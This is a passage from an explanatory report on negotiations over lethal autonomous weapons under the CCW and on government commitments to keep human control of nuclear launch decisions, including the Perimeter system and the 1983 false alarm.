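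These states disagree about how much of the result must be binding. Norway, which helped lead the push for negotiations alongside Brazil and Ireland, wants a binding instrument combined with practical guidelines. Cuba would ban lethal autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones too. France might join a treaty close to Norway's proposal, but nearly every state that makes these weapons would stay out of one like Cuba's.

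### What predicts a government's position?

A large arms industry is the best guide to which states hold back from a quick treaty, though it is far from perfect. Britain, France, Germany, Israel, South Korea and Turkey are all major arms exporters, and none joined the seven states that pressed for one. Turkey's reservations about source code and industrial activity show the commercial interest clearly. But Brazil and Norway also export weapons and lead the campaign for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots notes that the 46 states of 2025 included some that had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. A government that plans to own such weapons can still want rules, especially if it expects to follow similar rules anyway.

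An active threat also makes governments wary of giving up weapons. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had accepted a ban on anti-personnel mines in safer times, but in 2025, when they thought an invasion was possible, they decided to leave the treaty. The Reuters reporter Olivia Le Poidevin attributes such European withdrawals to threats from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members in a crisis for the same reason.

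A threat can also lead a government to support limits. Pakistan called for a ban and India resisted one, though they face each other across the same border. The Philippines, whose ships regularly confront Chinese vessels in the South China Sea, supports a binding treaty. A state that expects to fall behind its rival can gain from limits on both, if the rival would accept and obey them. Ukraine, which faces the greatest threat, has little reason to expect that of Russia, so this explanation fits it less well.

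Alliances with the United States only partly explain countries' positions. Britain, Germany and Turkey are in NATO and preferred a non-binding agreement, but Belgium, also a member, was one of the seven. Norway and Hungary are also members, and Hungary joined the states ready to negotiate in November 2025. The European Union is similarly divided. Its joint statement in September welcomed the experts' report and promised to build on it but did not ask for negotiations, although Austria and Ireland asked for them in their own names.

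Dependence on international law is a better predictor of small states' positions. Panama, Sri Lanka and Ireland could not win an arms race in autonomous weapons, so they lose little by renouncing them and gain some protection if others do the same. Singapore is the obvious exception. It depends on international law as much as any small trading state and says it shares the aspiration for binding rules, but it has well-equipped armed forces and doubts that a treaty without the main military powers would protect it.

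Ukraine may also depend on the law for foreign support. It has built much of its case for that support on Russia's violations of the UN Charter and the laws of war, and opposing new humanitarian rules alongside Russia would be hard to reconcile with that case. This is a guess at Ukraine's motives, since the November reports give only its position. A draft protocol from the experts restricting drones that can keep attacking after the enemy jams their links would be a better test. Ukraine would then have to weigh its legal case against weapons it may need at the front.

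## What have states agreed in negotiations, and where do they still differ?

The main military powers agree most closely on where to discuss autonomous weapons and differ most on what to ban and whether new rules should be binding. The table shows their positions in late November 2026, with the states that want a treaty in the last row.

| | Definition | What to ban | Required human role | Legal form | Forum |
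|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator | Nothing beyond existing law | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with no minimum | Non-binding | CCW |
| China | For its ban, five traits that must occur together | Use of weapons with all five traits | "Human control" and a means of suspension, with measures left to each country | Binding "when the conditions are mature" | CCW |
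| Russia | A fully autonomous unmanned device, excluding ordnance and existing systems | Nothing beyond existing law | Control in whatever form each state chooses | No new rules needed | CCW |
| Britain | A weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets | In national policy, weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" | Live supervision or limits set in advance | Non-binding | CCW |
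| France | Separates fully from partly autonomous weapons | Weapons wholly outside human control and a chain of command | A commander sets the task and its limits | Open to negotiations in September; reportedly against a binding law in November | CCW |
| India | Accepts the experts' 2026 working characterisation | No ban of its own; accepts the two-tier approach | Human accountability | No treaty for now | CCW, with no parallel process |
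| Israel | Accepts the experts' 2026 working characterisation | Nothing beyond existing law | Judgment spread over the weapon's whole life | Non-binding | CCW |
| Austria, Brazil and others | Accept the experts' 2026 working characterisation | Some weapons outright; several states would include those that target people | "Meaningful human control" | Binding protocol | CCW, with a mandate to negotiate |

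All of these states joined the consensus on 4 September 2026, when the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report containing "elements of an instrument". The elements are not binding, but they are the starting point for the next two years of talks.

The group had spent 30 days of formal meetings on them over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as governments commented. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists a draft report from July, followed by two sets of suggestions from the chair and a revision of 3 September. Much of the decisive bargaining took place in the final week. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

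### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The adopted paragraph still defines these systems by this capability. According to the United Nations transcript of the final day, the group considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

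This matters for weapons with more than one setting, as the example drone would be if it could either attack by itself or wait for approval of each target. It can count as semi-autonomous under the American directive if the army intends to use it only with approval. But it is an autonomous weapon under the Geneva characterisation even when it waits for approval, because it could attack without approval.

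Before the adoption, the chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a category from which the weapon selects targets. The Pentagon similarly distinguishes a discrete group from a general type. The American delegate later praised the characterisation as flexible and clear.

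The two ideas can conflict. A swarm that a brigade sends against one formation of tanks may also be capable of finding and attacking any tank in the valley. The swarm is always an autonomous weapon if the characterisation depends on capability, but its status changes from one mission to the next if choosing a specific group of targets takes it outside the characterisation. The chair told delegations to read the sentences together and consistently, but governments could still reach different answers.

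An earlier dispute concerned the word "identify", which the chair had restored in the December draft. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in January some observers worried the word would narrow the characterisation, because a weapon would have to identify, select and engage targets to qualify, rather than only select and engage them. The chair had added a sentence under which a weapon still qualifies if a person sets the parameters of its targets, but not everyone thought this was enough.

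### What the elements would prohibit

The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also prohibited using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, and using any autonomous weapon whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The July draft repeated the rule on effects, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called essential. Human Rights Watch says the adopted report contains restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international law.

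These prohibitions add little to existing law, which already bans inherently indiscriminate weapons. The rule on effects is the most useful because it applies a general duty to weapons that find their own targets. But it refers back to existing law, and governments disagree about what that law requires.

On 3 September the chair removed a stronger paragraph from the text. The December version had said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, records the chair's explanation that some delegations would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, and that "should" might weaken duties states already have. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia would have liked the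 text to address transfers.

The deletion also removed an exception that let states keep prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. According to Acheson, some participants had objected to this exception in January. The chair had taken it from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but without that treaty's requirements to report on the weapons kept.

The elements also contain no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC had asked for one in August, arguing that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk breaking the law. A target profile that describes an armed soldier may also match a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also feared that armed groups or criminals would acquire these weapons, and that police forces would adopt them even though human rights law permits force only as a last resort.

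It also asked to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier drafts had included such a limit, but the July draft left it out. Under that limit, a commander could still load a profile for tanks into the example drone, but not one for lorries that armies sometimes borrow.

### Control and human judgment

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but the adopted report requires "control and human judgment", an order in which "human" no longer clearly applies to control.

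Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegations to link the word to both nouns. Israel, which counts judgment over a weapon's whole life, preferred the change. It told the group that the old phrase could easily be read as requiring continuous human control over a weapon in operation, according to another United Nations transcript from that week. Britain argued that the judgment about the law must stay human, but that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses. A software limit that keeps a drone inside its search area would be a non-human control.

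Greece and Canada preferred the original order but accepted the new one because the surrounding text made clear what humans do. After the adoption, Italy described the human role as exercised "directly or indirectly". The reordering changed less than the dispute over it suggests. A commander who set the drone's profile and area could have claimed to control it under either version, though the new one makes that claim easier to defend.

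States found it harder to agree on whether people must be able to act on their judgment while the weapon is running. One proposal would have required people to keep this ability throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this would mean constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy. It also argued that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air-defence system when they have only seconds to react.

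The ICRC said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea can meet that standard without anyone approving each shot, while a drone searching a busy road may not meet it even with an operator watching. Control over effects is a better test than the presence of an operator, though applying it takes a good deal of judgment.

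The December draft also listed measures for putting control into practice:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself, or both.

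States disagreed about whether such measures are obligatory. The ICRC considered them a minimum and said governments had little reason to fear them, since they set no maximum area or period. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would make safeguards optional. The chair had also removed the number of attacks from the list, and Egypt, Ireland, Portugal and the ICRC wanted it restored.

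Panama said after the adoption that the report lacked some of the guidance on applying human judgment and control in practice, as well as the ethical considerations to which the December draft had required "due regard".

### The words that consensus cost

On 3 September, Switzerland called the chair's revised draft the minimum basis for going further, and Belgium said the group could not weaken it any more. The group weakened it the next day, and according to the Washington Post, American and Russian diplomats had the requirements of predictability, reliability and human review of targets removed. Switzerland and Belgium did not block the result.

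In the final days, negotiators also changed the wording on applicable law. An earlier version required autonomous weapons to comply with "applicable international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). Human Rights Watch liked this wording because it included human rights law. Israel objected that it would import obligations from other bodies of law into rules about armed conflict. The chair's summary of the adopted text refers instead to "international law applicable in armed conflict". Lawyers can still argue that human rights law applies in armed conflict, but the wording no longer supports using the text to regulate a police force.

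The chair also cut back a paragraph on how states deal with violations. The December draft had required effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents. On 3 September he said the paragraph now contained only what was needed "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

At least one provision seems to have become firmer. In the December text, states "should" conduct legal reviews of new weapons, but Turkey's statement on the final day lists the review paragraph among those that use "must". Turkey added that each state would carry out the reviews according to its own obligations, so the new wording may change little in practice.

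Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. On 3 September, the American delegate had described his concern as largely technical, saying that the text had to state legal principles correctly and make clear where it went beyond the law. Both accounts can be true, because no general rule of existing law explicitly requires a weapon to be reliable, so a government that wants a text to restate only existing law has a reason to remove the word. But the group's mandate also covered "other possible measures", and reliability could have stayed as one of those.

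### Would the example drone be allowed?

The drone is clearly an autonomous weapon under the characterisation, but the elements do not settle whether an army may use it.

In a desert where only enemy vehicles move, a commander can anticipate and limit the drone's effects by setting its target profile, search area and time period. Near a city, the commander can predict that the drone will destroy vehicles matching the profile but cannot know who will be standing beside them. One government could argue that anticipating the effects in these general terms is enough, while another could argue that the commander must be able to judge each strike. The text sets no maximum search area that would settle the disagreement.

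Jamming makes the matter even less clear. The December wording allowed a self-destruct mechanism instead of an ability to switch the weapon off. A drone whose radio link was jammed would therefore have satisfied that measure if it destroyed itself after 30 minutes, even if it had already hit a bus.

The answer would have been much firmer under the deleted requirement of human review. If a person must review each target that AI identifies before the attack, the drone may not attack while its link is jammed. Armies that expect jamming therefore also have a good reason to oppose the requirement.

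### The review conference of November 2026

The experts recommended that the CCW's review conference consider and endorse the elements, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. When the conference opened on 16 November, governments disagreed about how to continue it. Austria, Brazil and five other states wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had also called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. It had told the parties in September that the work would need several years, more sessions and perhaps subgroups for legal or technical questions.

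The proposal to open treaty negotiations failed because the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding approach. Russia's procedural objections had also taken up much of the week. Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal nature. According to Anews, they may recommend a binding protocol.

The two-year mandate is a compromise on time, though much closer to one year than to five. It also goes further than the old mandate, under which the experts formulated only elements of an instrument. The word "elaborate" does not exclude a treaty, since the United Nations has used it before for committees that wrote one. But the United States and Russia gave up very little on legal form, because the experts work by consensus and any government can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028.

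The United Nations and the ICRC judged the outcome differently. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. She was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention.

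The ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity and failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". In August it had asked for negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027. Nakamitsu was comparing the result with a collapse of the talks, which had looked possible that week, while the ICRC was comparing it with what it thinks civilians need. The ICRC has the stronger case on substance, because the conference's outcome doesn't require any army to do anything differently.

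### The votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show positions that consensus in Geneva hides. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The last three votes went as follows:

| Vote | In favour | How the main powers voted |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 161 | United States in favour; Russia, Belarus and North Korea against |
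| November 2025 | 156 | United States and Russia against; China abstained |
| October 2026 | 163 | United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea against; China and Iran abstained |

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but against the 2025 one, after President Trump had returned to office. The resolutions also changed. The 2024 text arranged informal consultations in New York, the 2025 text urged states to complete the elements of an instrument, and the 2026 text called for negotiations. The United States might have resisted the later texts under another president too, but the 2025 resolution did little more than urge the experts to finish their existing task.

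Support for a treaty is weaker than the 163 votes suggest. As the ICRC describes it, the resolution called on states to negotiate "an instrument", which need not be binding. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against it, but reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement a few weeks later. A better measure is the number of states that have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. It was more than 70 in August, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), and 76 in September.

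### Voluntary declarations

Some governments have also tried to agree on political commitments outside the CCW. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. The endorsing states commit to reviewing new systems for legality, having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, testing systems, training their users, and being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's directive.

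The declaration covers military AI in general, including target-recommendation software, which the CCW's experts do not regulate. It has no body to check whether states comply, and it does not require a human to approve an attack.

The other track is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, both the United States and China supported a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final statement, and both the United States and China declined.

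This record weakens the common argument for non-binding rules that major powers will join them more readily than a treaty. China and the United States both endorsed a general statement in 2023, but China dropped out as the commitments became more specific, and the United States later did the same. The American refusal in 2026 is consistent with the country's changed vote in the General Assembly, so it may reflect the administration's view of such commitments more than their content.

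### Consensus, or a treaty without the largest powers

The experts have until 2028 to produce an instrument that every party can accept. The September report suggests that it would describe the weapons broadly, restate existing prohibitions, and require control and human judgment in terms that each government could interpret for itself. Its advantage is that American, Russian, Chinese, Indian and Israeli officers would all work under the same text. If one of their drones hit a bus, investigators could at least ask how the commander had anticipated and limited the weapon's effects.

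A treaty negotiated elsewhere could go much further by banning autonomous weapons that target people, limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, and restoring the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. After the 2025 vote, Stop Killer Robots urged states to start negotiating "immediately, with all those who are willing to do so". But such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, so the example drone could become illegal for Austria and Mexico while the armies most likely to use it kept it.

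Supporters of a treaty disagree about moving negotiations out of the CCW. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September that holding them elsewhere could deepen divisions and split the effort between forums, according to the United Nations transcript. Panama doubted the value of another group that repeats ten years of discussion. It suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that were ready to negotiate in September are a majority of the convention's 128. However, the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as states adopted the convention in 1980, which was by consensus. A majority could therefore start negotiations despite Russian or American objections, but either country could probably still block the protocol's adoption.

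The Arms Trade Treaty is another model. Governments, including the major powers, negotiated it under a consensus rule, which allowed Iran, North Korea and Syria to block its adoption in March 2013. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within a week. Russia and China abstained, while the United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it.

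States that want binding rules could likewise take the experts' draft to New York in 2028. That gives them a reason to stay in the CCW until then and resist further deletions, because the draft would carry the compromises made in Geneva. They could strengthen it in New York, but they would risk losing governments such as Britain and France that might have accepted the weaker version. The draft would also need a way to check compliance if it is to restrain states that distrust each other, and the September elements provide for no inspections.

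## Will humans keep the decision to use nuclear weapons?

The United States, China, Britain and France have all said that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have promised less about the steps before and after that decision, where AI is more likely to be used. A leader with minutes to decide on retaliation depends on what the warning system reports, so AI in that system could influence the decision even if a person makes it.

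### From a sensor to a launch

A nuclear launch in response to an attack involves five steps:

- sensing: satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, and radars on the ground later track the missiles;
- warning assessment: officers judge whether the signals show a real attack, how large it is and where it is heading;
- option planning: planners match weapons to targets, mostly in peacetime, so that the leader can choose from prepared options;
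- the order: the leader decides whether to use the weapons, and how;
- transmission: command posts send the order in code to crews, who check the codes and launch.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take half as long or less. An American president who wanted to launch land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroyed them, a practice known as launch on warning, might have less than ten minutes to decide.

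AI could help at each step, for instance by distinguishing a missile's exhaust from sunlight on a cloud, suggesting targets, or routing an order around a destroyed relay station. Researchers have also tested language models as decision-makers in nuclear wargames. If AI fails during transmission, crews may not receive an order or may receive one that nobody gave. A false warning could lead a president to give an order he would not otherwise have given.

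The American military has shown most interest in using AI for the early steps of a nuclear decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI should help commanders make sense of data but must never make nuclear decisions for them.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

The Biden administration made the broadest promise in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, which committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning and option planning, and "executing" covers transmitting the order, so the promise extends beyond the decision itself. But the review did not specify which actions are critical or what the person must do. For example, an officer who has forty seconds to confirm the software's assessment is in the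 loop but may simply accept it.

Britain, France and the United States had made almost the same commitment that summer, in a joint paper for the review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). In its defence AI policy of June 2022, Britain also promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, whatever AI its strategic systems used.

The United States then tried to win wider support for the promise by including it in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI. It removed the promise from the revised version, so endorsing that version doesn't commit a state to anything on nuclear weapons.

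In October 2024, a White House framework barred US government agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. That December, Congress declared in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. A president can withdraw a framework or a posture review unilaterally. The act is law, but its provision on AI is a statement of policy and does not ban any particular system.

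In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a narrower commitment than the one Britain, France and the United States made in 2022. If software interpreted a pattern of flashes as 200 approaching missiles and a leader ordered retaliation without anyone checking the result, the leader would have kept the Biden–Xi promise, because a human made the decision. The 2022 wording would also require a person to take part in the assessment, because the assessment is critical to informing the decision. It would not require that person to look at the original sensor data.

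The narrow statement still had some value because China and the United States could agree on it without revealing how their warning systems work, and because it gave other governments wording they could repeat. But neither country can check whether the other is keeping the promise.

### States that have promised less

Other nuclear states have been slow to make the same commitment. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, takes note of affirmations by China, the United States, France and Britain, and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It cites none from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

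Most of these governments have at least made clear who can order the use of nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear doctrine, which President Putin revised in November 2024, reserves the decision for the president. One of its conditions for using nuclear weapons is reliable information that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, but it does not specify who or what must judge that the information is reliable. India and Pakistan each give the decision to a command authority under political leaders. These rules establish who decides, but they allow the decision-maker to rely on an automated warning. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

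A North Korean law of September 2022 requires the country's forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. The law does not mention AI, and it may mean only that officers would act on orders they had received in advance.

A policy of never using nuclear weapons first would make false warnings less dangerous if the country that adopted it waited for a nuclear explosion before retaliating. China restated its no-first-use policy in April 2026, and India has a similar policy with exceptions. But the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese armed forces describe preparations to launch on warning, before an enemy's warheads land. If China launched on a false alarm, it would use nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating.

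### The General Assembly's demand

Mexico and other states proposed the 2025 resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It is much wider than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers the systems around the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also expresses concern that AI could distort the information leaders act on and shorten their time to respond.

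It urges the nuclear states to publish policies under which these systems stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also urges them to explain how they put those policies into practice, as far as national security allows. The Assembly cannot enforce these requests.

The First Committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The United States and Russia voted against it. On 1 December the General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China, Britain and France therefore did not support it, although it quoted their own promises.

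The American delegation gave its main public reason when it voted against a broader resolution on military AI in the same session. It feared the beginnings of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects this fear with President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. The fear is a weak reason to oppose the nuclear resolution, since the United States had promised in 2022 most of what the Assembly demanded. Secrecy is a better reason and could apply to all the nuclear states, because a government that explained exactly how people check its warnings might help an enemy deceive those people.

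The resolution credits the 2022 wording on "informing and executing" only to France and Britain, although the United States had joined them in that paper. The new US administration may not have wanted to stand by that wording, but this is a guess.

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. China's statement to the NPT review conference in April 2026, *Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control* (Sun, 2026), supports the point about rivalry. Sun called for a treaty on no first use and rejected an American proposal for multilateral talks on nuclear arms control and strategic stability, arguing that the United States was trying to pass its special responsibility for disarmament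 to others. He did not mention AI, even though preventing nuclear war was the first subject of his speech.

The American and Chinese governments discussed AI later in the year. After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue. As announced, neither measure extends the 2024 promise to cover warning or targeting.

### Two bills in Congress

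The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 would turn the narrow promise into American law. It would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Senator Ed Markey and three House members from both parties.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to select targets for nuclear weapons or to carry out a launch or detonation. Her office, in *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon’s Use Of Artificial* (2026), called this an "absolute prohibition". But the bill does not define "selection". If software finds a mobile missile launcher in satellite pictures and a planner adds it to a target list, the Pentagon could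 argue that the planner selected the target.

The bill does not ban AI in nuclear warning systems. Its definition of "high-consequence" military AI mentions any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications, but the controls would apply to such a use only after the defence secretary designated it. The uses the secretary must designate include nuclear targeting and launch, which the bill bans anyway, but not warning.

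If the secretary did designate warning software, an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it in writing, after it had been tested under realistic conditions and the ways it can fail had been recorded. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first using it. The people accountable for the software would need the practical ability to override it and, where technically feasible, enough information to understand its main outputs. This last requirement comes closest to addressing the problem of a leader acting on a warning nobody has checked.

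The table compares how far each text reaches.

| | Warning | Choice of targets | Decision to launch | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, French and American wording, 2022 | Human involvement in critical actions | Human involvement in critical actions | Human | Human involvement in critical actions |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
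| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Human control and oversight of command systems | Covered only where command systems do it | Systems may not initiate it | Human control and oversight of command systems |
| Senate committee's draft, 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | AI banned | No separate ban |
| Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | Controls if the secretary designates it | AI banned | AI may not replace human judgment | AI banned |

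The committee left Gillibrand's targeting ban out of its draft, and her bill, which has not become law, will lapse in January. The launch ban has gone further, but the full Senate has not passed it. The Senate withdrew the motion to open debate on the defence bill nine days after the vote on it failed, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The ban's best chance was then the joint version that the House and Senate were still negotiating in early December. Since the House text leaves more to the Pentagon, the ban probably depends on the Senate's negotiators insisting on it.

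### How automatic is Perimeter?

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation in the 1980s. The system, called Perimeter, can send launch orders after an attack has destroyed the normal means of sending them. The Soviet armed forces tested it in 1984 and put it into service in 1985. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear expert and former missile launch officer, described it to the Western public in 1993.

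Its central component is a set of command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly, they broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles still on the ground. The United States kept rockets with similar transmitters until 1991.

The disagreement is about what launches the command rockets. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on the testimony of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter. In this account, the leaders activate the system in a crisis. Sensors then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, shock waves and radiation, while the system checks whether its links to the leadership still work. If explosions have occurred and the links have failed, authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who decide whether to launch the rockets.

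Other accounts describe a system that needs no officers. For a Pentagon study in the early 1990s, John Hines interviewed former Soviet officials, who contradicted each other about whether sensors alone could trigger a launch. Hoffman reports that designers considered a fully automatic version and that the leadership rejected it, so some of the disagreement may come from confusing that version with the system the Soviet Union built.

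Russia has confirmed only part of this. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of its missile forces, said that Perimeter was in service and could send orders to launchers that other signals could not reach. His statement supports the account that Perimeter can transmit orders, but it does not establish who would give them. It is also unclear whether Russia has since changed the human role or added AI.

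Yarynich's account is the most detailed, and in it people are involved in both activation and launch. But it concerns the Soviet system, and the officers in the bunker would have little information. If they had no contact with Moscow and sensors were detecting nuclear explosions, they might see the launch as a decision the leadership had already made.

### The case for automatic retaliation

A government might want such a system because it fears a "decapitation" strike, which kills the leaders or cuts their communications before they can order retaliation. An enemy that believes this would work has a reason to strike first in a crisis. If retaliation will follow even after the leaders are dead, the enemy gains much less by killing them.

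Automatic retaliation might also let leaders wait before launching. A president who fears losing the chance to retaliate may launch on a doubtful warning. Yarynich thought Perimeter reduced this pressure because Soviet leaders could hold back until they knew whether the attack was real.

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier missiles were leaving American presidents too little time to respond. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces according to choices the president had made earlier. Such a system would act much sooner than Perimeter, which in Yarynich's account waits for nuclear explosions and broken communication links. A system that responds to a warning could start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

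Governments can also make retaliation more certain without giving a machine the decision. Missile submarines are hard to find, so they are likely to survive a first strike. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An enemy therefore cannot rely on preventing retaliation by killing the prime minister, but people still write the instructions and carry them out. Countries that depend on land-based missiles benefit less from this approach and have the strongest reason to consider automation.

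A system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so the system could hardly have deterred American leaders then, though it could have reassured Soviet leaders.

### The false alarm of 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Relations with the United States were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at a warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the reports were a false alarm.

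Petrov reported a false alarm because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars did not confirm the launches. He later said he had not been certain. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

Petrov's job was to assess warnings, and he could not have launched anything. Soviet commanders might also have rejected the warning even if he had passed it on as genuine, so the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is too strong. But a promise to keep only the launch decision in human hands would have allowed a machine to do his job.

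Nuclear attack is so rare that even an excellent warning system may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a system detects every real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If a real attack comes on one day in a million, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real one, so the chance that a given alarm is real is about 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the chance of a real attack would be much higher in a war.

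If a radar checks each satellite alarm, and confirms every real attack but only one false alarm in a thousand, the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises to about 91 per cent. This figure holds only if the radar's errors are independent of the satellites'. If one AI program interprets the data from both, a single fault could produce both a false warning and a false confirmation. An enemy could also corrupt the data, a danger that Klare says many experts have raised.

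In November 1979, a training programme made computers show a massive Soviet attack. American officers directly checked independent satellites and radars and found no missiles. Petrov's clue, the small number of missiles, would not have helped them because the apparent attack was so large.

AI could make some false alarms rarer, and a modern program might well recognise the reflections that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983. People also make mistakes, as in January 2018, when an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the public a false missile alert. But engineers have no records of a large nuclear attack on which to train the software, so they must rely on simulations and missile tests. A person with an independent source of information is most useful in unusual conditions that the simulations and tests leave out, as happened with sunlight on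 clouds in 1983. None of the commitments that governments have made requires that person to have an independent source.

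## Who decides when AI runs, defends or attacks critical infrastructure?

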